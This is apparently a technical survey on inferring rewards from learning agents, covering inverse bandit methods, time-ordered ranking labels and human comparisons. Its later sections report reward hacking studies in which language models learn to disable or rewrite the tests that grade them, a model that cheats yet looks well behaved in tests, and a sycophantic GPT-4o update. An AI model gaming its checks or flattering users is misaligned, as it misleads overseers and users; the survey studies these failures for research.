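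A *Boltzmann-rational* learner takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t$ is its current estimate of the rewards. A higher $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature, makes its choices less random. The learner's estimates must also converge to the true rewards, in the sense that its largest errors at each step, summed over $T$ steps, total at most $f(T)$, a function that grows more slowly than $T$.

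Hardly any learner is both a Boltzmann learner and a no-regret learner. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. A Boltzmann learner that knows these rewards exactly still takes the worse action 27% of the time, so it loses 0.27 per step on average, and its regret never stops growing at that rate. This extra randomness makes its behavior informative about the rewards.

### Three measures of success

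The observer's estimate at step $t$ is $R_t$, and $\hat a_t$ is the action that looks best under it. $\pi_R$ stands for the Boltzmann policy for a reward function $R$. The three measures are

$$D_{\text{BR}} = \sum_{t} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(\hat a_t)\big)$$

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{R_t} \,\|\, \pi_{R^*}\big)$$

$$D_{\infty} = \sum_{t} \max_a \big|R_t(a) - R^*(a)\big|$$

The first measure, the *best-response distance*, is the reward the observer would lose by acting on its estimates. The second compares how a Boltzmann learner would behave under the estimated and the true rewards. The third is the largest error in any action's estimated reward. The observer succeeds on a measure if its total grows more slowly than $T$.

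If two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0 and the observer estimates 0.6 and 0.4, the best-response distance for that step is zero because the observer still ranks the right action first. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence between the two policies is 0.08, and the largest reward error is 0.4.

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action ($D_{\text{BR}}$) | Possible | Open, conjectured possible |
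| The Boltzmann policy ($D_{\text{KL}}$) | Impossible | Open, conjectured possible |
| The rewards themselves ($D_{\infty}$) | Impossible | Possible |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the same answers for environments with many states. At least with one state, a guarantee for the rewards partly settles the two open entries. If no estimated reward is off by more than 0.1, the action that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the true best one, so a guarantee for the rewards implies one for the best action. A similar argument covers the Boltzmann policy. A conjectured bound of order $\beta\sqrt{mT}$ for $m$ actions remains unproved. It would hold even if the learner rarely takes some of the actions, a case in which the existing guarantee weakens badly.

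### Why a no-regret learner reveals only its best action

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the observer only has to copy it. At the first step it names any action. After that, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did at the previous step and 0 to everything else. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess costs at most 1. From then on, the observer's loss at step $t$ equals the learner's loss at step $t-1$, so

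$$D_{\text{BR}} \le 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big) \le 1 + f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ is now the limit on the learner's regret. If Alice loses at most 30 points to bad openings over 1,000 games, Bob loses at most 31 by always playing the opening she used last. He needs no theory of how she learns, but he also finds out nothing about how the other openings compare.

With many states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the paper gives a bound of $f(T)$ plus the number of states. This bound seems to need the further assumption that one wrong move can't do lasting damage. Suppose the first move leads permanently either to a state that earns 1 point at every later step or to one that earns nothing. The observer has to choose a first move before seeing the learner's. If the observer chooses the wrong one, it loses nearly $T$ points, even though there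 are only three states and the learner may have no regret.

The impossibility proof uses a learner that takes action 1 at every step. With two actions, this learner has no regret if the rewards are (1, 0), and none if they are (0.5, 0.5), because then both actions are equally good. The observer sees the same actions in both cases, however long it watches. The Euclidean distance between the two reward functions is 0.71, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 1,000 steps, the observer's total error is therefore at least 354 in the worse case. The best it can do is guess the midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), at every step.

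This ambiguity is more serious than an unknown additive constant in the reward, since both candidates sum to 1 and still differ. Their Boltzmann policies also differ, choosing action 1 with probabilities 73% and 50% when $\beta = 1$, so the second measure fails too.

The learner in the proof never learns anything, but *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a learner that does explore and still reveals no more. Over $T$ rounds, an *explore-then-commit* learner tries its options at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then always takes the one with the highest average reward. Out of a million rounds it spends about 10,000 exploring, so its average loss is small. The exploration follows the same pattern whatever the rewards are, so the observer can learn only which option had the highest average.

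### Estimating rewards from overall frequencies

For a Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an *averaging strategy*. The observer computes the share $p_t(a)$ of past steps on which the learner took action $a$, treats these shares as a Boltzmann policy, and solves for the rewards:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} \ln p_t(a')\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The constant sets the sum of the rewards, which an observer cannot infer from behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a learner that chooses two actions 73.1% and 26.9% of the time has rewards that differ by 1, as in the two-action example for Jacq and colleagues' formula.

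Once the learner has tried every action, the largest error at step $t$ is, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, no more than

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m(T-1)/\epsilon)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets accounts for randomness in the learner's actions, and the second accounts for the learner's errors about the rewards. $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action in either the observed shares or the true Boltzmann policy. Dividing by it weakens the bound when an action is rare, because the strategy, like Jacq and colleagues' formula, takes logarithms of small probabilities.

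Suppose a learner already knows the rewards and chooses between two actions, with $\beta = 1$, 10,000 steps and a 5% chance of failure. If it takes the rarer action 27% of the time, the bound on the final error is about 0.39. If it takes the rarer action 1% of the time, the bound is about 10, more than twice the true reward difference of 4.6, and lowering it to 0.39 would take about 11 million steps. The bound also doesn't cover the time before the learner has tried every action, which can be long when there are many actions.

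This gets worse when the learner is more decisive. When the rewards differ by 1, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 reduces how often the learner picks the worse action from 27% to 0.7% and makes the first term about eight times as large. Assuming the wrong $\beta$, like assuming the wrong temperature, only rescales the estimated rewards.

The strategy ignores the order of the actions, so shuffling the record would not change the estimate. Suppose a learner chooses between the two actions at random for 1,000 steps and then follows the correct Boltzmann policy. After 2,000 steps the pooled shares are 62% and 38%, which gives an estimated reward difference of 0.47 instead of the true value of 1. After 10,000 steps the estimate is 0.89. The learning period only biases the estimate, and the bias fades as later behaviour outweighs it. The information comes from the mistakes the learner keeps making after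 it has finished learning, so this guarantee does not support ranking behaviour by date or inferring rewards from policy changes.

### How a count of choices yields a reward

Guo and colleagues show that an observer who knows the learner's algorithm can infer the rewards from the learning period itself. They study bandits with noisy rewards between 0 and 1, and need only one record of one learner. They estimate each option's *gap*, the difference between its average reward and the best option's.

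One of their learners uses *successive elimination*. It tries each remaining option once per round and keeps a running average of the rewards. After $n$ tries of each, it drops any option whose average is at least $2C$ below the highest, where

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

The learner drops an option as soon as the difference in averages reaches $2C$, so an observer who sees the option's last try can estimate the gap as $2C$. With $T = 100{,}000$, an option dropped after 2,303 tries has a $C$ of 0.1 and an estimated gap of 0.2. One dropped after 368 tries has an estimated gap of 0.5.

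Their other learner, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), always takes the option with the highest sum of average reward and $C$, where each option has its own $n$. When UCB last switches from a worse option back to the best one, the two options' sums are nearly equal, so the gap is roughly the difference between their values of $C$ at that moment.

The table shows roughly how often each algorithm would try the worse of two options in 100,000 rounds. These estimates hold if the averages match the true rewards, UCB last tries the worse option near the end, and explore-then-commit explores for exactly $T^{2/3}$ rounds.

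| True gap | Successive elimination | UCB | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92 | 22 | 1,077 |
| 0.5 | 368 | 87 | 1,077 |
| 0.2 | 2,303 | 497 | 1,077 |
| 0.1 | 9,210 | 1,732 | 1,077 |

This is consistent with the impossibility result, which covers every learner whose average loss vanishes, including those in the last column. Guo and colleagues assume a learner from one of the first two columns, whose behaviour depends on the gap. The two reward functions in the impossibility proof have gaps of 1 and 0. A learner that uses successive elimination would drop the worse option after about 92 tries with the first, and would most likely keep alternating for all 100,000 rounds with the second, so the observer could easily tell the two reward functions apart.

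To estimate the gaps from the counts, the observer needs to know which algorithm the learner used. After 368 tries, the estimated gap is 0.5 if the learner used successive elimination but 0.23 if it used UCB. Guo and colleagues show that the counts are enough to rank the options, but that a general formula based on the number of tries alone can have an error that doesn't shrink as the record grows. An observer that knows the algorithm but not the constant in $C$ can still find the gaps up to a common factor. It can tell, for example, that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another.

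When the observer knows the learner's algorithm, the observer's error falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tries, almost as fast as if the observer had seen the rewards. Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better. A good learner soon abandons the worst options, so their values are the hardest to estimate. An inefficient learner is therefore more useful to watch. With two options, four times the regret roughly halves the observer's error.

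They confirmed these patterns in simulations, including one based on battery-charging experiments. Each option was a charging protocol, and its reward the battery's expected lifetime. From the order in which a UCB program tested 20 protocols, the observer estimated lifetimes it had never seen, with accuracy that improved as the record grew. This use is realistic because the people running such experiments often choose a standard algorithm and could say which one.

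### What happens when the observer has the wrong learner in mind

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy an observer loses by treating a learner as an expert who makes occasional random mistakes. Their simulated humans chose among four options that gave a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. After only five choices, the observer calculated how plausible every combination of probabilities was. The table shows the logarithm of the density the observer assigned to the true combination. This value would have been zero before the observer saw anything.

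| Simulated human | Observer assumes the right learner | Observer assumes an expert with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (a model of human play) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index (a near-optimal strategy) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |

For three of the five learners, the observer with the wrong assumption estimated the learner's preferences less accurately than if it had watched nothing. It treated the learner's early choices as preferences, though they were partly guesses.

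The last learner in the table repeats its choice after a reward of 1 and switches at random after a 0. It plays badly over the long run because it leaves even the best option whenever that option gives a 0. But an observer can work out exactly what the last reward was from each choice. Chan and colleagues used this learner as the human in a version of the task where a robot sees which option the human wants and then decides which one to take. Over 50 rounds, the robot and human together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy with direct access to the rewards.

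The robot's intervention also changes what it can learn. Bob can safely copy Alice's last opening because she keeps exploring on her own. But Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that always takes the human's most frequent choice can get stuck on an inferior option if the human favours whatever has worked best so far. The human never sees the alternative and keeps asking for the same option, which reinforces the robot's choice. The robots they trained to help avoided this by first trying the options equally often for the human.

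A robot's help can do harm if the robot assumes the wrong kind of learning, not only if it assumes no learning. The first learner in the table gained 2.13 points from the robot's help when the robot had the right model. The same learner lost 2.18 points when the robot assumed Thompson sampling, and 3.95 when it assumed the learner was already an expert. But the upper-credible-limit learner gained about as much from a robot that assumed Thompson sampling as from one with the right model.

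### Following beliefs that change

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to recover both the true reward and the learner's changing beliefs about it. In a *contextual bandit*, each decision comes with its own set of options and their features. They apply this to liver transplantation, where the options for each arriving organ are the patients on the waiting list, and the features include age, weight difference and blood-test results. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner is unsure of the weights.

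Their first algorithm assumes that the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It alternates between two steps:

1. Given a guess at the true weights and the learner's initial beliefs, sample sequences of hidden rewards and beliefs that would explain the observed decisions.
2. Adjust the guess so that these sequences become more probable.

The second algorithm drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs change smoothly. It recovers the beliefs but not the true reward.

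To measure accuracy, the team had simulated learners make decisions about real patients and organs. The table shows the error in the recovered reward weights for five of the seven learners. Guessing equal weights gives an error of 0.477.

| Simulated learner | Bayesian updates | Soft policy improvements | No learning assumed | Date order (T-REX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the reward from the start | 0.121 | 0.231 | 0.252 | 1.482 |
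| Thompson sampling | 0.149 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 1.463 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.161 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 1.447 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.225 | 0.266 | 0.266 | 1.428 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 1.438 |

The Bayesian method had the lowest average error for all seven learners, although its lead was negligible for the learner that forgets. Jacq and colleagues' method, adapted to this setting, did hardly better than a method that assumes no learning.

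Ranking decisions by date did far worse than guessing. The team labelled each later decision as better than each earlier one, but every decision concerned different patients. If later patients are sicker, their outcomes may be worse even if the decisions have improved, and the labels then reward the wrong features. This is a harder test than the one Brown and colleagues used, in which robots repeated the same task.

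Splitting a learner's record into periods also leaves less data for each estimate. Fitting a separate reward to each fifth of the Thompson-sampling learner's record, to follow its changing beliefs, gave an average error of 0.369. Using tenths raised the error to 0.407. A single fixed reward for the whole record gave 0.206, even though the beliefs were changing throughout. The Bayesian method got 0.140 because it links each belief to the one before it. For short records, pooling all the data, as the averaging strategy does, may be better than splitting it.

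A later method, *IBCB* (2024), replaces the sampling with a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In one test, its fit to held-out behaviour was 0.84, and the fit of a method that assumes no learning was 0.82. This difference is within the reported spread.

Hüyük and colleagues also ran their second algorithm on real decisions by American doctors, using records of patients registered between 1995 and 2020. Two blood tests, for clotting and kidney function, had little influence in 2000 and became much more important during the decade. The transplant system introduced a severity score in 2002 that relies heavily on both tests. The tests' influence later fell as more patients received exemptions from the score, and rose again from 2015, when a cap on exemptions took effect. The algorithm had no information about any of these events.

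The doctors are real people whose behaviour changed, but mainly because of new rules, so the result shows little about learning from experience. Their true priorities are also unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them. A third test in the same score, for liver function, gained importance only around 2008. The team offers possible clinical reasons for the delay, but an error in the method could also explain it.

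### Tests on people who were learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report no experiments. Guo and colleagues used only programs as learners, as did Chan and colleagues. Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice players, but ranked them by score rather than by date. So apparently no one has tested date order or the policy-update methods on people recorded while they were improving.

Researchers have often studied people in bandit tasks, but they usually set the rewards and infer how people learn, rather than infer the rewards from people's behavior. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) does this with an online experiment. Of 206 participants given one set of rewards, 53 performed well and did better than standard algorithms. The paper attributes their success to good prior expectations about the task.

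Expecting a learner to follow successive elimination would mislead an observer who counts choices. Suppose someone has 100 choices to make and gives up on an option after five tries because it looks unpromising. Under successive elimination, this would imply that the option's average reward is 2.7 below the best option's, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even with the largest possible gap, 1, the learner would need about 37 tries before dropping the option.

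The best evidence on people comes from online advertising auctions, where bidders adjust their bids over many rounds. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, infers how much a click is worth to a bidder. It assumes only that the bidder's regret is small, not that the bidder uses a particular algorithm. Because the observer knows the auction's rules, they can calculate how many clicks any other fixed bid would have won and what those clicks would have cost.

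Suppose a bidder won 10 clicks for $20. A higher bid would have won 15 clicks for $35, and a lower bid would have won 6 clicks for $10. If the bidder has no regret, the 5 extra clicks from the higher bid were worth at most the extra $15, so a click is worth at most $3. Likewise, the 4 clicks the lower bid would have lost were worth at least the $10 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least $2.50. Allowing a regret of $1 widens the range to between $2.25 and $3.20.

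This too is consistent with the impossibility result. In a plain bandit, each option's reward is a separate unknown, so an option the learner never takes could have any reward. Here the only unknown is the value of a click, and the rules determine everything else.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tests the method on people in a simulated series of ad auctions. The experimenters assigned each player a value per click, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from standard methods, which assume that bidders have already reached an equilibrium. But the assumption of small regret held only for players with high values, because those with low values bid significantly too much. An observer who trusts the assumption would tend to overestimate what a click is worth to those low-value players.

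A follow-up, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), relaxes the assumption by treating sequences of choices with lower regret as more likely, instead of setting a firm limit on regret. On the same auction data, and on an earlier set of experiments with simple two-player games, its estimates were consistently more accurate than those based on equilibrium. Noti, in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, points out that the paper did not make the harder comparison with methods that model how people actually behave in repeated games.

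These experiments come closest to Bob's situation, with human learners, hidden values and a known right answer. But regret is a sum over rounds, so shuffling the rounds would not change it, just as shuffling does not change the averaging strategy's estimate. The experiments show that an observer can infer what people want while they are still learning, but they do not test whether the order of people's choices improves the inference.

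## Automatic rankings compared with human comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss treats all preference labels alike. If Alice's grandfather watches two of her games and prefers the later one, the label is the same as if Bob had ranked the games by date. But her grandfather judged how she played, while Bob's label reflects only the direction in which her play changed with practice. The two labels agree if practice brought her play closer to what her grandfather values, and Bob cannot check whether it did.

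| | Human comparison | Time-ordered label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | A person's judgement of two trajectories | The direction in which training moved the learner |
| Cost | Seconds to minutes of someone's time per pair | Almost nothing once the record exists |
| Typical error | Random slips, and biases that raters share | Temporary setbacks, and anything else that changed during training |
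| Objective it carries | What the rater wants, as far as the rater can see it in the trajectories | Whatever rewarded the learner |
| Ability to correct that objective | Good, if the rater notices the problem | None |

Human comparisons and time-ordered labels both carry little information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a comparison gives only one bit, so people may have to spend more time comparing trajectories than they would rating each one on a scale. A person comparing two bad attempts also can't indicate that both are bad. Time-ordered labels have the same limitation, and it probably matters more for them because a learner's early attempts are mostly bad.

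### Random and shared mistakes

Suppose one behaviour is better than another by $d$, and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels flip at random. With plenty of data, the difference in the fitted rewards is

$$\hat d = \ln \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-d)}{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-d) + \epsilon\,\sigma(d)}$$

A true reward difference of 2 shrinks to 1.4 if 10% of the labels flip, and to 0.8 if 25% do. The better behaviour keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

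Shrinking reward differences can still do some harm, because large differences shrink more than small ones. Suppose a robot can deliver either one parcel, worth 5, or two letters, worth 2 each, and people have only compared each item with delivering nothing. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the fitted rewards are 2.1 for the parcel and 1.4 for each letter, so the robot wrongly chooses the letters. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers corrects this if the assumed error rate is right.

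More data does not correct an error that the labels share. In the earlier example of a model whose later version uses more bulleted lists, ranking responses by date leads the observer to estimate a reward 1.8 higher for responses with lists, although readers don't care about lists. The standard error of this estimate falls from about 0.3 with 100 pairs in which only one response has a list to about 0.03 with 10,000 such pairs, so the observer becomes more certain of a wrong estimate.

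Human raters can also share the same mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Some experts had raised concerns, but according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither the usual evaluations nor small user tests had shown a problem. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after its release, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

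Ranking by date would have placed the flattering version above its predecessor, and users' ratings might have done the same. The company could reverse the change because it also judged the model by other standards, which an observer with only the dates doesn't have.

### Correct comparisons and the wrong reward

Tien and colleagues showed on several simulated tasks that even error-free comparisons can produce the wrong reward. For their main results, they took the labels from each task's true reward rather than from people.

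In one task, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. In the others, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on someone's arm. For each task, the team recorded 324 trajectories from a well-trained policy, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, and labelled all 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They fitted a reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss and checked it on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward for comparison.

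| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the worse policy, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the reinforcement learning. For feeding, the learned reward gave a return of 277 to the policy trained on it and 124 to the policy trained on the true reward.

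Most of the recorded feeding attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which works as well as distance while the spoon is in front of the face. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because fast movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the data.

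Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 0% to 1% at itch scratching. On HalfCheetah, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 pairs or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network receives as an input. Brown and colleagues' date-order policies also ran furthest on HalfCheetah, so that result may be a poor guide to tasks with more complicated goals.

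Noise in the labels made the policies worse. One simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and got only about 3% of pairs wrong. Reward networks trained on its labels ranked new pairs at least as well as those trained on error-free labels, but the resulting policies did far worse, and adding more noisy labels seemed to hurt. This happened even though, in theory, the fitted reward differences should converge on the true ones with enough labels from such a judge. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that noisy labels made a learned reward easier to exploit. The calculation that random mistakes only shrink reward differences holds for behaviour that the data cover well, but a policy in training soon moves beyond that behaviour.

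A judge may also see things that aren't in the network's input. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with a network that could observe the food, but only 4% of the time with one that couldn't, because it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. Bob has the same problem if Alice responds to something he can't see, such as her grandfather's expression.

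Human annotators can keep correcting the learned reward while the policy trains, which should be their main advantage over a fixed ranking. Tien and colleagues tested this by adding comparisons of the latest policy's trajectories over 50 rounds, again labelled using the true reward, but the policy still performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues had much more success with the same approach on other tasks.

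The team also tried trajectories from a learner's checkpoints instead of from noisy copies of an expert. On Reacher, the resulting policies were no better. The labels still came from the true reward, so this tested the source of the trajectories, not ranking them by when their checkpoints were saved.

Labeling pairs by date probably makes such errors more likely, because the network can learn to reward a useless feature that merely changes during training. With labels from the true reward, this would happen only if the feature correlated with success. Checking the learned reward on new pairs won't expose the error, because those pairs are also labeled by date.

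### Whether the approach is circular

A learner improves only because something already rewards it, such as a score, a teacher or its own sense of success. One can therefore object that inferring a reward from a learner is circular, because somebody must already have had the reward and could have trained on it directly.

Each step from the designers' wishes to the learner's behaviour can also lose information. Designers write a reward to express what they want, the learner trains on that reward, and the observer sees only the resulting behaviour, which can't reveal more about the designers' wishes than the reward itself does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even a hand-written reward as imperfect evidence of what its designer wants, which the robot can trust in the training environments but not necessarily elsewhere.

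The objection fails when someone other than the observer has the reward. A bidder in an ad auction, for example, has little reason to reveal what a click is worth. Behaviour may then be the only evidence available, though the observer may learn no more from it than the best action.

A developer who already has the reward may still want it in a denser form, such as the single-step scores that progress advantage gives. These scores add no information about the goal, but they could reduce the labelling needed if they prove reliable despite Zhu and colleagues' results.

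Wanting to outperform the learner is a weaker reason to infer a reward from its trajectories. T-REX's HalfCheetah policy ran much farther than the best trajectory in its data, but a policy trained on the true reward ran over four times as far as T-REX's. Anyone with access to that reward would have done better to let the learner keep training. Outperforming the learner is valuable when the observer lacks the reward or the learner can't continue, as when a person stops practising.

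### Learners that get better at cheating

Ranking trajectories by date carries over whatever reward the learner was trained on, including a faulty one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. The models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A model writes its answer in one file, but it can also edit a second file, which contains the test that checks the answer. Apart from a basic reward for formatting, the training reward depends on whether the test passes. The team also checked each answer against the original problem, but used this hidden true reward only for measurement.

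The team first trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by changing the test so that it always succeeds. The team then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated at first, but began to do so within 100 steps. By the end, the training reward had risen, the true reward had collapsed, and the model cheated in 96% of its attempts with randomness switched off and 85% with randomness on, nearly always by disabling the test.

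Llama-3.1-8B learned from the same solutions but hardly cheated. Of eight models that did reinforcement learning without first imitating o4-mini, only two learned to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues did not rank attempts by date, but the Qwen run suggests what would have happened if they had. Suppose 1% of attempts at the start and 85% at the end involve cheating, and every late attempt is labelled better than every early one. In pairs where exactly one attempt involves cheating, that attempt would be labelled better 99.8% of the time. A reward that depends only on whether an attempt involves cheating would then be 6.3 units higher for cheating, and a policy trained on it would learn to disable the test. A person who read the test file would reverse nearly all of these labels, but a person who saw only that the test had passed would not.

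The conclusion can also depend on which part of the run the observer sees. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that spent about 10 training steps trying to rewrite their tests, mostly without success. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting tests and succeeded. An observer who saw only the first 25 steps would conclude that honest attempts are better, while one who began watching at step 10 would conclude that rewriting tests is better.

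Longer records may be less trustworthy. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between measured and real performance widened as coding agents had more steps to improve their programs. On one benchmark, 73.8% of evaluations showed measured gains without real ones, and on another 46.8% did. Spacing checkpoints widely reduces random ranking errors, but it could make it more common for a checkpoint to rank higher because of gains that aren't real.

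Human comparisons can miss such a decline when it is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the share of new questions answered correctly fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training score rose. Suppose people compare answers from before and after the decline and care only about correctness. If the two versions' mistakes are independent, exactly one answer is correct in 36% of pairs, and in about 60% of those it is the earlier version's. They would need nearly 300 comparisons to be reasonably sure that the model had got worse.

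People may also compare outputs that don't show the problem. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat but appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, so comparing its ordinary answers would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Using both kinds of label

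Jeon and colleagues offer a way to combine different kinds of evidence about a reward. They treat each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, some of which the person may never have considered explicitly. A *grounding function* $\psi$ turns each option into a trajectory. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

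where $r$ gives the return of a trajectory and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable choice. When someone compares two trajectories, the options are those trajectories and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to switch it off or do nothing. They correspond to a robot that stays where it is and one that carries on, so the robot can infer that the person prefers the former. To combine several observations, one multiplies their probabilities, each with its own $\beta$.

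The framework covers choices by people. One could extend it to time-ordered labels by treating the later trajectory in training as chosen over the earlier one, with a low $\beta$ because the label is less reliable. Jeon and colleagues already treat an improved trajectory as a choice over the original, but in their case a person makes the improvement.

A low $\beta$ gives limited protection against mistaken time-ordered labels, because they can greatly outnumber human ones. Suppose an observer is deciding between two reward functions, one that scores honest solutions 2 higher than cheating and one that scores them 2 lower. Each human label in favour of honesty, with a $\beta$ of 1, multiplies the odds of the first reward by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Each time-ordered label in favour of cheating, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, divides them by only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2. But 1,000 such labels cancel out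 100 human ones, and a single training run can easily supply 1,000. This calculation also assumes that the labels are independent once the reward is known, whereas labels from a run that drifted towards cheating all contain the same mistake.

A better calculation would allow for the chance that the whole run pursued the wrong goal. Suppose this chance is 10%, and a run with a wrong goal cheats in this way 10% of the time. If honesty is really better, the probability of a record that consistently favours cheating is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If cheating is really better, it is about 0.91. The record then shifts the odds towards cheating by a factor of 91, however many pairs it contains, and three human labels are enough to outweigh it. These probabilities are invented, and choosing them well would be the difficult part in practice.

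Jeon and colleagues also propose choosing the next type of feedback by weighing the information it is expected to provide against its cost. In their tests, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses human comparisons instead of demonstrations or alongside them, and has the robot select the comparisons expected to be most informative. A time-ordered ranking could replace the demonstrations, and people could then check the pairs whose order is least certain.

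Measurements of how many human labels this would save are hard to find, but one can estimate the saving for a short list. A judge who never makes mistakes can need 29 comparisons or more to rank 12 trajectories from scratch, because there are 479 million possible orders and each answer at best halves the number that remain. If the judge starts from the date order and moves each trajectory down until it beats the one below, 11 comparisons are enough to confirm a correct ranking. Each pair in the wrong order adds at most one comparison, so a ranking with 10 of its 66 pairs in the wrong order takes at most 21.

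The saving matters only when comparisons are slow or expensive, and it depends on the learner pursuing roughly the right goal. If the learner cheated more and more throughout the record, the date order would be backwards, and the same procedure would take all 66 comparisons.
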